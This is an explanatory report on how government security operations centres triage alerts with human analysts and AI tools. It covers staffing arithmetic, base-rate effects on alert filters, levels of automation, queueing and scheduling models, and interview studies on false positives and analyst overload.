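# Human analysts and AI alert triage in government security operations centres

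## What a government operations centre does with an alert

A security operations centre is a staffed unit that monitors computer networks, investigates signs of attack and starts the response when an attack is confirmed. Its analysts work daily with alerts, which are machine-generated notices that some recorded activity may be an attack. They cannot study every alert with equal care, so they triage them, deciding which to close, which to investigate and in what order. Software has long done some of this sorting, and AI systems now do more of it. These systems range from filters that close an alert before any person sees it to language-model agents that run queries and take investigative steps on their own.

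*Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a centre's role as limiting the damage from attacks that get past an organisation's preventive controls. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a not-for-profit company that works closely with the US government, puts the number of centres in the thousands, no two of them organised exactly alike. Its predecessor, *Ten Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2014), describes centres ranging from five-person teams to national coordination centres, and reports that a typical one takes in tens or hundreds of millions of events a day. An event is any recorded occurrence, such as a login or a file download, and nearly all events are harmless.

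### Whose networks the main centres watch

Much government monitoring is local. US federal law requires agencies to monitor their own networks, and GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), a report by the congressional audit office, describes the programme that supplies them with tools for it. Above the local centres stand a few national agencies:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) watches the civilian departments and agencies of the US federal executive branch.
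- The National Security Agency (NSA) helps defend US national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or serve military and intelligence work.
- The UK's NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, runs some sensors and filtering services for government departments, which also do their own monitoring.
- The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) does similar work for Australia's federal government bodies through its Australian Cyber Security Centre.
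- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, watches federal government networks with sensors on devices, on networks and in cloud services.

National agencies vary considerably in how much they can see of other organisations' networks. *Ten Strategies* describes the typical coordinating centre, one that sits above other centres, as having little view of individual machines and limited authority. This is less true of CISA now. CISA's *Securing Federal Networks* reports more than 920,000 endpoint agents (monitoring programs on laptops and servers, not AI agents) across 51 agencies. In one case CISA has described, an agency shared what it knew about an attack, and CISA staff confirmed within minutes which other agencies had vulnerable systems and alerted them. An archived notice, CISA's *Security Operations Services*, also describes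 a round-the-clock detection and response service for civilian agencies, in partnership with the Justice Department. Two centres may therefore be watching the same official's account, one in the department and one above it.

### A foreign login at 03:00

In a hypothetical case, someone signs in to a senior official's email account at 03:00 on a Tuesday, using the correct password, from a country where the official has never worked.

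The sign-in service writes a log record, which goes to the centre's SIEM (security information and event management system). According to the NCSC, a SIEM takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts for triage. Here a rule compares the country of the sign-in with those of the official's past logins and raises an alert. All these steps are automatic, and they have to be because there are millions of events a day.

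Software can first take over a judgement that people used to make between the SIEM and the analyst's screen. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 publications and other records, divides this work into four stages: a filter removes alerts that are very probably harmless, a ranking model orders the rest, a correlation model groups alerts that belong to one attack, and a language model explains or summarises them for the analyst. In the 03:00 case, a filter might suppress the alert, closing it without anyone knowing it had existed, because the address belongs to a commercial privacy service that many travellers use. Or a correlation model might link it to a burst of failed passwords on the same account an hour earlier, which would move it to the top of the queue.

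If the alert survives, a tier 1 analyst, the person who looks at an alert first, opens it at 03:04. According to *Security Operations & Incident Management* (Debar, 2021), a reference text written for a UK government-backed project, she can ignore the alert, follow a procedure to react to it, or escalate it to someone more skilled. She checks the official's travel calendar, whether the login passed a second security check such as a code on a phone, and whether the device is familiar. *Ten Strategies* puts the usual time for this at between one and 15 minutes, and discourages tier 1 staff from digging deeper because they may miss what arrives in the meantime. A language-model assistant could answer her questions or draft her notes, but she would still do the lookups and make the decision. An AI agent could run the lookups itself and, if the centre allowed it, close or escalate the alert without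 her.

The calendar shows no travel and the device is new, so she opens a case and escalates it to tier 2. Software can also do this step, and *Ten Strategies* already suggested in 2014 that some automatically generated cases go straight to tier 2. The tier 2 analyst works out what happened, such as whether the session read mail or set up a rule that forwards copies to an outside address, and whether the same network address touched other accounts. An AI agent can run many of those searches, but someone still has to decide whether the results amount to an incident. A full answer can take weeks. Larger centres often add a third tier. Ndichu and colleagues assign it forensics and the search for intruders whom no alert has revealed.

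The next step is containment, which means limiting the attack. The analyst could end the session, disable the account, block the network address, refer the matter to an outside body or keep watching. *Ten Strategies* gives three reasons for holding back. The activity may be harmless. The response may disrupt the organisation's work more than the intrusion does, a serious concern if the account belongs to someone in the middle of a negotiation. Defenders also sometimes learn more by watching a live intruder than by examining the machines afterwards. Software can disable an account in seconds where official rules allow it, but acting faster doesn't resolve any of these concerns.

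The day shift arrives at 08:00 for handover, the transfer of open cases and their context from one shift to the next. MITRE gives passing information between shifts as a basic example of communication inside a centre. The night analyst needs to tell the day shift that the account is disabled, that nobody has yet reached the official, and that nobody should restore access on the basis of a phone call alone. If the analyst leaves out that last point, the attacker could regain the account by ringing the help desk at 08:30. A language model can draft the handover note from the case record, but it can't include a suspicion that the night analyst never wrote down.

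### Keeping one chair filled

An alert at 03:00 gets a prompt human response only if someone is awake to read it. Packt's *SOC environment responsibilities*, a chapter from a practitioners' manual, lists four ways to arrange this: a team large enough for shifts, an outside provider, an on-call roster, or offices in several time zones that each work their own daytime. The last option rarely suits a government whose security-cleared staff all work in one country.

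Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours a person, that requires 4.2 people, before allowing for leave, illness and training. If each person is away for eight weeks of the year, the figure rises to just under five (4.2 × 52 ÷ 44). Three half-hour handover overlaps a day add 10.5 hours a week, which raises the figure before absences from 4.2 to about 4.5.

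*Ten Strategies* reports that large centralised centres commonly have two to six tier 1 analysts on each shift. By the same arithmetic, allowing for the eight weeks away but no overlaps between shifts, they would need roughly 10 to 30 people to fill those seats. Tier 1 often covers every hour of the week while the rest of the centre keeps office hours, so at 03:00 the least experienced staff may be on duty without the people best able to judge a strange login.

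Longer shifts tire analysts more but require fewer handovers, when information can be lost. The *Shift Operations & Handoff Standard*, an open template by one individual and not a strong authority, compares three eight-hour shifts a day with two twelve-hour shifts worked four days on and four off. The twelve-hour pattern has two handovers a day instead of three, and the template gives it a minimum staff of 8 to 10, against 12 to 15 for the eight-hour pattern. Hours alone can't explain that gap, since four on and four off averages 42 hours a week, barely more than 40. The template presumably assumes more people on each eight-hour shift, or more slack.

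This calculation covers only coverage, so a manager can't use it to tell whether two people can keep up with the queue. An analyst who spends one minute on each alert could clear 480 in an eight-hour shift, but only 32 at fifteen minutes each. *Ten Strategies* calls any formula for tier 1 staffing "hazardous at best", because the number of alerts depends so heavily on how well engineers have tuned the sensors and the SIEM. Overload is still a common complaint, and Ndichu and colleagues cite industry reports of growing backlogs.

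### Right and wrong answers

Every attempt to tell attacks from harmless activity has four possible outcomes:

- **True positive:** the login is an attack, an alert fires and the analyst treats it as an attack.
- **False positive:** an alert fires on harmless activity. The official is at a conference abroad and can't sleep.
- **True negative:** the activity is harmless and no alert fires.
- **False negative:** the login is an attack, and either no alert fires or someone closes the alert as harmless.

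When an analyst correctly closes the alert about the sleepless official, the sensor has produced a false positive but the analyst has made no mistake. Ndichu and colleagues calculate the false positive rate from the analyst's verdict, as the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels malicious. They also define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A "false positive rate" for a sensor can therefore measure something quite different from one for a triage team, and anyone comparing two products or two studies needs to know which rate is being used.

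False positives and false negatives also have different consequences. A false positive takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, or leads to a locked account if the analyst believes it. A false negative may expose months of an official's correspondence, and the centre may never find out. Suppression makes false negatives especially hard to count, because a person has to review closed alerts to discover that one was real.

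### From advice to unsupervised action

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Each can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, independently of the others, so a single level of automation may not describe a whole centre. In the 03:00 case, the gathering is fully automatic, a rule does the first analysis, and a person makes the choice and gives the order. Debar described a similar pattern across the field in 2021, with monitoring, analysis and planning fully or partly automated and the automation of execution less mature.

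The model's treatment of choosing and acting draws on an older ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. Six broader degrees are enough to classify most triage tools.

| Degree | What happens to the official's account |
|---|---|
| No help | The analyst reads the records and decides alone |
| Advice | Software lists the options or recommends disabling the account |
| Action on approval | Software disables the account once the analyst agrees |
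| Action unless vetoed | Software disables it after five minutes unless the analyst objects |
| Action, then report | Software disables it and tells the analyst |
| Unsupervised action | Software decides and acts, and no person reviews it |

An alert filter belongs in the last row if nobody later checks the alerts it closes, because it then makes the whole triage decision without a person. This is easy to miss because the filter doesn't change any accounts and looks like routine maintenance. A cautious centre could forbid software to disable accounts but let a filter discard thousands of alerts a night, and its managers might sincerely believe that people make all the decisions.

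In practice, the middle rows can also work like the lower ones. A five-minute veto is a real safeguard when the analyst has nothing else to read, but with forty alerts waiting, it is close to letting the system act and then report. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination from them. They judge a design first by its effects on the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. For example, an AI agent that handles every routine login may free the analyst for harder cases but also take away the practice that taught her what an ordinary login looks like.

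### What sets government centres apart

The most obvious difference is classified data. Alerts from a classified network generally have to stay on systems approved for that level, where only people with the right clearance can see them. A commercial language model on an outside server can't be used on these alerts until the government has approved it for such material. Secrecy also limits what analysts can tell other staff. An analyst may know from a classified report that a foreign intelligence service uses the address behind the 03:00 login, but be unable to tell the help desk why the account is disabled.

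Authority is more complicated. A company's centre usually answers to the same executives as the network it defends, and a commercial provider works under a contract with its client. A national agency deals with public bodies that have their own heads, budgets and legal duties. *Ten Strategies* distinguishes centres with no authority, which can only advise; centres with shared authority, which get a vote; and centres with full authority, which can direct others to act without waiting for approval. Even a centre with full authority needs agreement from senior people to disable a key server. Centres also tend to have more power after an attack than before one. They can often disconnect a machine in response to an attack, but usually can't order a preventive configuration change across an organisation. A national agency's authority depends partly on statute, so software acting on its behalf needs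 a legal basis as well as a technical connection.

State attackers are the third difference. CISA (2024) described an exercise in which its testers, without notice, imitated a long-running nation-state operation against a federal civilian organisation. A patient intruder with a stolen password can look much like an official working late, and tier 1's few minutes per alert are poorly suited to telling them apart. State attackers are also more valuable to watch. *Ten Strategies* notes that national centres put much of their effort into studying adversaries, in extreme cases with a separate team for each adversary or region. Automatic containment can hinder that work, because disabling an account within seconds warns the intruder that they have been detected.

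Each of these features is also found outside government. Defence contractors hold classified data, and foreign intelligence services target telephone companies. *Ten Strategies* was written mainly for US federal agencies, but its advice is also meant for companies and universities. Researchers have done much of their measuring in commercial centres, and those findings should apply fairly well to alert queues, shift rotas and night-shift fatigue in government centres. They are a much weaker guide to who may disable an account on another agency's network.

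## How rare attacks and limited staff constrain triage: the models

### The base-rate calculation

An alert filter can classify 99% of alerts correctly and still leave analysts with a queue in which 99% of alerts are false. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explained why this happens with intrusion detectors, and the same argument applies to alert filters. The argument uses three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks. The detection rate, d, is the share of alerts from real attacks that the filter keeps. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of false alerts that it keeps.

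Of all the alerts that arrive, a fraction b × d are real and survive the filter, and a fraction (1 − b) × f are harmless and survive it. The real share of the surviving queue is therefore:

b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a centre receives 100,000 alerts a day and 10 of them are real, a base rate of 0.01%, about what Ndichu and colleagues report from one large operating environment. Suppose also that its filter keeps 99% of real alerts and removes 99% of harmless ones. On an average day, 9.9 real alerts and about 1,000 harmless ones get through, so only 0.98% of the remaining alerts are real. At ten minutes each, these alerts take 168 analyst-hours a day to read. That requires seven analysts on duty at all times, more than the two to six tier 1 analysts usual on a large centre's shift. The filter also discards an average of one real alert every ten days.

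Axelsson illustrates the same numbers with a medical test. If a test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how many healthy people took the test.

Better detection hardly changes the queue. A filter that kept every real alert would raise the real share from 0.98% to 0.99%. Removing more of the harmless alerts changes it a great deal, provided the filter still keeps 99% of the real ones:

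| Harmless alerts removed | Alerts left per day | Real share | Analyst-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,010 | 1% | 168 |
| 99.9% | 110 | 9% | 18 |
| 99.99% | 20 | 50% | 3 |

As the last row suggests, half the alerts in an analyst's queue are real only when the false-alarm rate is about as small as the base rate. A rate that low is hard to reach without losing attacks, because a filter that discards alerts scoring below a threshold will usually discard more real ones as the threshold rises. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) argue in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives, which makes sense if most of the possible gain would come from reducing false positives.

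Axelsson's own example was a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that flagged every intrusion record and only one harmless record in 100,000 would be wrong in a third of its alarms. Cutting its detection rate to 70% lowered the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. He compared the one-in-100,000 rate with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those detectors are long obsolete, and he had to assume the number of intrusions because nobody had good measurements, but the formula doesn't depend on those detectors or that assumption.

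A second, independent piece of evidence can raise the odds that an alert is real far more than a slightly better filter can. The filter multiplies those odds by d ÷ f, which is 99 here, raising them from 1 to 9,999 to 1 to 101. An independent check with the same error rates would multiply them by 99 again, making them almost even. A correlation model is meant to use this effect when it links the 03:00 foreign login to an earlier burst of failed passwords. But the two signals may share a harmless cause, such as a tired traveller mistyping a password in a hotel, in which case the second adds much less.

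*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a related dilemma. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyses policies based on waiting times as a compromise. Waiting allows more evidence to arrive but also gives an intruder more time.

### When a review pays

Reviewing an alert is worth the cost when:

chance of attack × chance that the analyst recognises it × loss prevented > cost of review

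Suppose, for illustration, that reviewing an alert takes ten minutes of an analyst's time and costs $10, that the analyst recognises 90% of attacks, and that catching one prevents a loss of $1 million. Reviewing an alert that the filter kept then prevents an expected loss of about $8,800. Reviewing an unfiltered alert prevents an expected loss of $90, which is still nine times the cost. Only the alerts the filter discarded cost more to review than the review is expected to save. About one in a million of them is real, so the expected saving is 91 cents.

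On cost alone, this centre should have people read all 100,000 raw alerts. That would take about 16,700 analyst-hours a day, or nearly 700 people reading at any moment and some 3,400 on the payroll. A realistic shift of three analysts on duty around the clock, spending 80% of their time on alerts, can read only about 346 of the 1,010 alerts in the filtered queue. Reading the next alert would cost $10 and be worth $8,800 on average, so capacity runs out long before reviews stop being worth their cost. A manager can add capacity over a year by hiring, but can't hire in time for tonight's shift.

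When capacity is fixed, analysts need to decide which alerts to read first. If two possible attacks would cause equal losses and analysts are equally likely to recognise either, an alert with a 2% chance of being real that takes two minutes to check should come before one with a 5% chance that takes fifteen. Severity scores alone don't give this order because they leave out the analyst's time.

Software that recommends escalation needs a similar rule. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) escalate an alert when its probability of being real exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. They assume that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 9.09%. At that threshold, the example centre would close a typical alert from its filtered queue, because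 the alert has less than a 1% chance of being real. If a missed attack costs $1 million and a review costs $10, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. The decision to escalate therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost ratio, and Chowdhury and Tanvir tested theirs only in simulation on a public benchmark, without analysts. Government centres have particular trouble setting the ratio because nobody can reliably estimate the monetary value of months of an official's correspondence.

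Ghifiardi (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, avoids some of this difficulty by comparing systems that stay within a set limit on harmless escalations. A manager may find it easier to say how many harmless escalations senior staff can handle than to put a price on an espionage case. The limit alone does not show how many attacks a system misses.

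### Looking for the attacks a filter discarded

In the example centre, having analysts review a random sample of suppressed alerts will rarely show a manager what the filter misses. The filter suppresses about 98,990 alerts a day, of which on average 0.1 is real, or one in 990,000. If that proportion is p, the chance that a random sample of n alerts contains no real one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n has to be about 3 ÷ p, or roughly 3 million alerts, which is as many as the filter suppresses in a month. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 494,000 hours, or about 280 years of one analyst's work, and the check would still fail if the analyst didn't recognise the real alert.

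Smaller samples are mostly falsely reassuring. An analyst who re-reads 100 suppressed alerts every day for a year has less than a 4% chance of finding a miss. Even if the filter were far worse and discarded half of all real alerts, a full year of checks would still have about a one-in-six chance of finding none of them. Spot checks can reveal other faults, such as a badly written rule that hides every alert from one department, because an analyst can see that mistake without finding an attack.

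Alerts repeat, and in Ghifiardi's study of 74,909 production alerts, which the paper doesn't identify as governmental, the test set had only 503 distinct feature patterns. Reading one alert of each pattern would be far quicker than reading 3 million, but it helps only if attacks produce different patterns from harmless activity. A login with a stolen password may have the same recorded features as a login by a travelling official.

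Seeded test attacks are a better way to measure misses. A test team safely imitates an attack, or inserts the alert that one would produce, and records what it did and when. It then checks whether the alert reached an analyst. Axelsson defines the detection rate similarly, as the result of testing a detector on scenarios known to be intrusive. Every seeded alert counts as real, so the result does not depend on the base rate. If a filter loses 1% of real alerts, 300 independent seeded tests, which take about ten months at one a day, have a 95% chance of exposing at least one loss.

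The result applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Testing three hundred versions of the same foreign login adds little to testing one. Axelsson reports that in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, which used simulated traffic based partly on a US Air Force base, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. A state attacker has good reason to choose a method that isn't in the test set. Unannounced exercises such as CISA's imitation of a nation-state operation come closer to testing whether such methods would be detected, but each is a single trial and can't provide a precise miss rate.

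### When more review appears to catch fewer attacks

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) find in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* that a centre that reviews every alert catches fewer attacks than one that reviews only a few. Their simulated system has three detectors, covering the network, individual machines and industrial equipment, and raises an alert when any of them fires. With AI assistance, it detects 98.4% of attacks and raises alerts on 14.3% of harmless activity. An analyst then reads a random share of the alerts, recognises 90% of the real attacks among them and mistakes 5% of the harmless alerts for attacks.

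As the share reviewed rises from 12% to 100%, the rate of false alarms acted on falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. Final detection also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885.

The fall in detection depends entirely on the model's assumption that the system acts on every alert nobody reads. An unread alert about a real attack therefore counts as a caught attack, and an analyst can only affect detection by mistakenly overruling a correct alarm. Aljumaily and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations and add that review becomes more worthwhile if automatic responses sometimes fail.

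In a centre where only a person can order containment, an unread alert leads to no action. Detection is then 0.984 × share reviewed × 0.90, and the results look like this:

| Share of alerts reviewed | Detection if unread alerts are acted on | Detection if unread alerts are dropped | False-alarm rate if acted on | False-alarm rate if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.106 | 0.126 | 0.001 |
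| 25% | 0.959 | 0.221 | 0.109 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Under this assumption, more review always catches more attacks, so the model doesn't support cutting human review in general. Its finding that review can lower detection applies to a centre that would otherwise have acted on every alert automatically.

Acting on everything also does a lot of harm. In the simulation, 2% of activity is hostile. For every 10,000 events, reviewing 12% of alerts instead of all of them stops about 17 more attacks but leads to action against nearly 1,170 more harmless events. That is 68 wrongful actions, such as locked accounts, for each extra attack stopped. If only one event in 10,000 were hostile, the figure would be close to 14,000.

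Aljumaily and colleagues' equations don't produce the "interior optimum" they describe, a best amount of review somewhere between none and all. With the alert threshold fixed, detection falls in a straight line as review increases, so it is highest with no review. If each miss, false alarm and review carries a fixed penalty, the total penalty also changes in a straight line, so the best choice is to review everything or nothing, or any amount if the penalties balance exactly. An intermediate optimum needs a further condition, such as a cap on false alarms.

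The random choice of alerts also affects the results, as the paper acknowledges. About 12% of the simulated alerts are real. A centre that reads 12% of its alerts and drops the rest has a detection rate of 0.106 with random selection, but could reach about 0.86 with perfect ranking. An actual ranking system would fall between the two, and the paper has no data from an operating centre to show where.

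### Queues and rotas at a US Army laboratory

In practice, unread alerts usually wait a while before anyone gives up on them. Rajesh Ganesan, Sushil Jajodia, Ankit Shah and colleagues, several of them working with the US Army Research Laboratory, have spent years modelling that wait and the staffing needed to shorten it. Some of their models use figures from a government centre, but the results come from simulations, not trials on live shifts.

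In *Dynamic Scheduling of Cybersecurity Analysts for Minimizing Risk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Ganesan, Jajodia and colleagues defined risk as the percentage of significant alerts that analysts don't examine thoroughly. They compared a fixed rota, built for the average daily load, with one that added on-call staff based on a forecast of the load. The on-call system reduced overall risk and spread it more evenly between days. Under this definition, an alert that has been thoroughly examined no longer adds to risk, even if the analyst reached the wrong verdict.

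Altner, Rojas and Servi (2016), in *A Two-Stage Stochastic Program for Multi-shift, Multi-analyst, Workforce Optimization*, addressed a similar problem with three shifts a day, three types of analyst, several on-call options and unknown demand. In more than 150 test cases, their method took three minutes and came within 6% of a lower bound on the best possible solution 99% of the time. This is good evidence that managers can compute such a rota, but not that the rota catches more attacks.

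*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), which tries to break the Army model, gives the most detailed account of it. In the model, an average of 1,919 alerts an hour arrive at a centre that can inspect 1,920. Alerts arrive at random, and every first inspection takes the same time. An on-call analyst adds 240 inspections an hour, which allows 15 seconds for each. If each alert took ten minutes, the same flow would occupy about 320 people at once, so the model describes a quick sort before any real investigation.

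A centre this close to its limit has almost no spare capacity to absorb chance surges in alerts. For this kind of queue, the long-run average number of alerts waiting is ρ² ÷ 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the inspection rate. With 1,919 arrivals and 1,920 inspections, the average is about 960 alerts, but with 5% more capacity than arrivals, it is about 10. A little spare capacity therefore shortens the queue far more than a staffing chart would suggest, and a manager who removes it because everyone seems to be coping may create a backlog even if attacks do not increase.

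*Two Can Play That Game* describes where the Army centre finds spare capacity. In the model, analysts spend 80% of a shift on alerts and the rest on reports, training and writing detection signatures. When the queue grows, managers first move the remaining 20% of analysts' time to alerts, then help out themselves, and finally bring in on-call staff. Under normal conditions the backlog averages 1,175 alerts, and the centre accepts an average of one hour to deal with an alert. An average of more than four hours, or a backlog of more than 4,350 alerts, is unacceptable. Without extra help, a 10% surge would take the backlog from its usual level past 4,350 in about 17 hours.

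The on-call budget covers 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks, and a learned policy decides when to use them. To test the policy, Shah and colleagues trained a simulated attacker that could add alerts and had access to the backlog and the centre's remaining budget. The attacker failed to overwhelm the centre as long as it could add no more alerts than the centre had extra inspections.

The centre calls in staff for at least 15 minutes at a time, in blocks worth 60 inspections, and the original model assumed that an attacker's extra alerts also came in blocks of 60. When the researchers dropped this assumption, the attacker could use a small number of alerts to exhaust the centre's on-call budget and then flood the queue at will. After they retrained the policy against this tactic, a further search found no other harmful one. This is reassuring only about the tactics the search could discover,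 and the weakness had come from an assumption about batch sizes that few managers would think to question.

An overloaded centre can also use spare capacity at other centres. In *Adaptive Alert Management for Balancing Optimal Performance among Distributed CSOCs*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues model an organisation with several independently managed centres and a central program that moves alerts from overloaded ones to the others. In simulation, a learned policy kept waiting times more even than fixed rules or ordinary load balancing did, mainly by moving smaller batches earlier. A government would first need to settle whether analysts in one agency may see another's alerts, and whether they hold the right clearances.

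Some models consider the quality of inspection as well as its speed. *Understanding Tradeoffs Between Throughput, Quality, and Cost of Alert Analysis* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2019) treats timely analysis, the mix of expertise and the budget as requirements that a centre must meet together. Some of the same researchers included analyst mistakes directly in a later model of commercial outsourcing, *An Outsourcing Model for Alert Analysis in a Cybersecurity Operations Center* (Shah, Ganesan and colleagues, 2020). In that model, analysts differ in speed, pay and the number of attacks they wrongly dismiss, and each client sets a maximum error rate. The model assumes that better-paid analysts are both faster and more accurate. It also limits an assignment to 12 hours, but doesn't increase an analyst's error rate as the hours pass.

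### The analyst as a fixed number

All the models that include analyst error share that simplification. They take the analyst's accuracy as an input, so they can't show how it changes with fatigue, boredom or a long run of false alarms. The omission matters because analysts can easily lose more real alerts than the filter does. In the example centre, an analyst team that recognises 90% of attacks and reads the whole filtered queue will wrongly close about one real alert a day, ten times as many as the filter loses. If the team recognises only 70%, it will wrongly close three a day.

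Axelsson had some reason to expect a decline, because studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships suggested to him that most would lose faith in a warning system if half its alarms were false. In the example queue, 99% are false. In 2000 he knew of no comparable experiments on intrusion detection, and queueing theory cannot provide the missing number.

The same gap makes it hard to predict how an AI assistant will affect triage. Suppose an assistant cuts the time per alert from ten minutes to two, so that the three analysts can read all 1,010 daily alerts instead of 346. If they had previously picked alerts at random and recognised 90% of the attacks they read, they caught about three a day. The assistant would increase that number even if it made them less careful, as long as they still recognised at least 31% of attacks. But if the centre already ranked its alerts perfectly,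 they were catching nearly nine a day, and any drop in the share they recognised would mean catching fewer.

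## What fieldwork and surveys show about overload and shift work

Researchers who have studied operations centres from the inside can explain fairly well why alerts wear analysts down. They know much less about how an analyst's accuracy changes over a shift, and the staffing models leave this out too. They did most of this work in commercial centres. The fullest data on fatigue at a national-security agency come from NSA operators, whose work differs from triage in important ways.

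### Why two interview studies disagree about false positives

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners online and interviewed 21 people from seven operations centres, five of them in the UK. Some of the centres served government customers, and one belonged to a British defence organisation. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. One lead analyst told the interviewers that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them. The 99% in the title reflects this remark and is not a measurement.

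Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these alarms were what one incident responder called benign triggers, where the detection rule works as written and the activity really happened, but for a legitimate reason. For example, rules that flag outdated versions of Java go off constantly at companies that still run a lot of old Java. The alert about the sleepless official would be another case, since the login did come from an unusual country. Other false positives come from badly written rules. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

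A better rule could distinguish a mention of furniture from a database command. But only a person or software with access to the official's travel plans can dismiss the login alert, so a more accurate detector does little to reduce benign triggers.

Three years earlier, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) had reported nearly the opposite in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. They interviewed ten managers and eight analysts from airlines, construction, education, finance, information technology and professional services, but none from government centres. Fifteen of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue. The paper's summary states that nobody considered them one, but its results table lists one analyst and two managers who complained of a high false positive rate.

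| | Alahmadi and colleagues | Kokulu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | 21, four of them managers | 18, ten of them managers |
| Place of work | 10 at outside providers, 11 in-house | 5 at outside providers, 13 in-house |
| Interview question | "what proportion of events detected are false positives?" | "Are there too many false positives in your organization's SOC systems?" |

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions asked. An analyst can think that nearly all alerts are harmless without thinking there are too many, if they see closing them as their job. The number of false positives analysts report also depends on how they define the term. They will report many if they include benign triggers, but may report few if they count only the tool's mistakes.

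Whether analysts work in-house or for an outside provider probably matters too. Alahmadi and colleagues list five interviewees who complained that intrusion detection systems raise mostly false alarms, and all five worked for outside providers. In-house staff complained as well, but they can often ask a colleague what a strange event was, while a provider's analysts see only what the client chooses to share. Some providers' analysts also described pressure to report every doubtful alarm, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. Kokulu and colleagues had 18 interviewees, most of them in-house, and all of them said they tuned out false positives by hand as they met them. One manager warned that tuning away every false positive would mean missing some real attacks.

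The high share of managers in the earlier study is a less convincing explanation, because those managers complained about false positives slightly more often than the study's analysts did.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, treat the Kokulu result as an exception to most research on analysts. It looks less exceptional given the most common complaint in the Kokulu study, poor visibility of the network. Five of the seven analysts who answered that question raised it, as did six of the ten managers. An analyst who doesn't know which devices are on the network, or what they are for, can't quickly dismiss a benign trigger. Complaints about too many alerts and complaints about too little information may therefore describe much the same problem.

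Neither study can show how common the problem is. Both research teams relied heavily on personal contacts, and Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 of the 57 people they invited.

### How many alerts matter in one centre's log

Alert counts don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but they still depend on definitions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million network alerts that one operations centre logged between 2018 and 2022. The centre protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, so the alerts come from a research network, not a government department's. According to Ndichu and colleagues, only about 0.01% of the centre's daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The base rate in the worked example of the filter comes from this figure.

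The 115 million alerts over four years average about 79,000 a day, and 0.01% of that is about eight. The number of attacks is lower still, because a single intrusion can set off many alerts. The centre's archive holds 227 reports of true attacks from 2002 to 2022, or about 11 a year, so an analyst there could work for weeks without seeing one.

The other 99.99% of alerts include attack attempts as well as benign triggers, as the paper's title suggests, so they were not all false positives. When a hostile machine scans the network and finds nothing to exploit, the alert correctly indicates hostile intent, but there is nothing to contain. A foreign ministry that state attackers probe every day might have far more attempts and fewer benign triggers, but a log from one research centre can't show whether it does.

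Two respondents to the Alahmadi survey gave much higher shares. One said that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and the other said that 50 in every 200 were legitimate. They were describing alerts that had reached an analyst, whereas Yang and colleagues counted everything in the log. In the worked example, the filter alone raised the share of real alerts from 0.01% to about 1%. A manager who uses one of these percentages therefore needs to know whether it covers alerts before or after filtering.

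Daily alert volumes have the same weakness. Nearly half of the Alahmadi respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while a few received more than 100,000 in centres with fewer than 20 analysts. Practitioners who helped design the survey used "alert" for the output of a single tool and "alarm" for what a SIEM produces after combining several alerts. One centre can look 20 times busier than another because it counts alerts before they are combined.

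### How analysts reach a verdict

Analysts in the Alahmadi interviews said that during triage they ask whether the activity is still going on, what was running on the server, and whether anyone has changed the network recently. They tended to start with the tools they trusted and gave less weight to alerts without an explanation. In the survey, 58% said they processed alerts using their sense of normal network activity, and 47% said they used the severity rating. Analysts build that sense over months on one network, so a new recruit is slower even with the same software.

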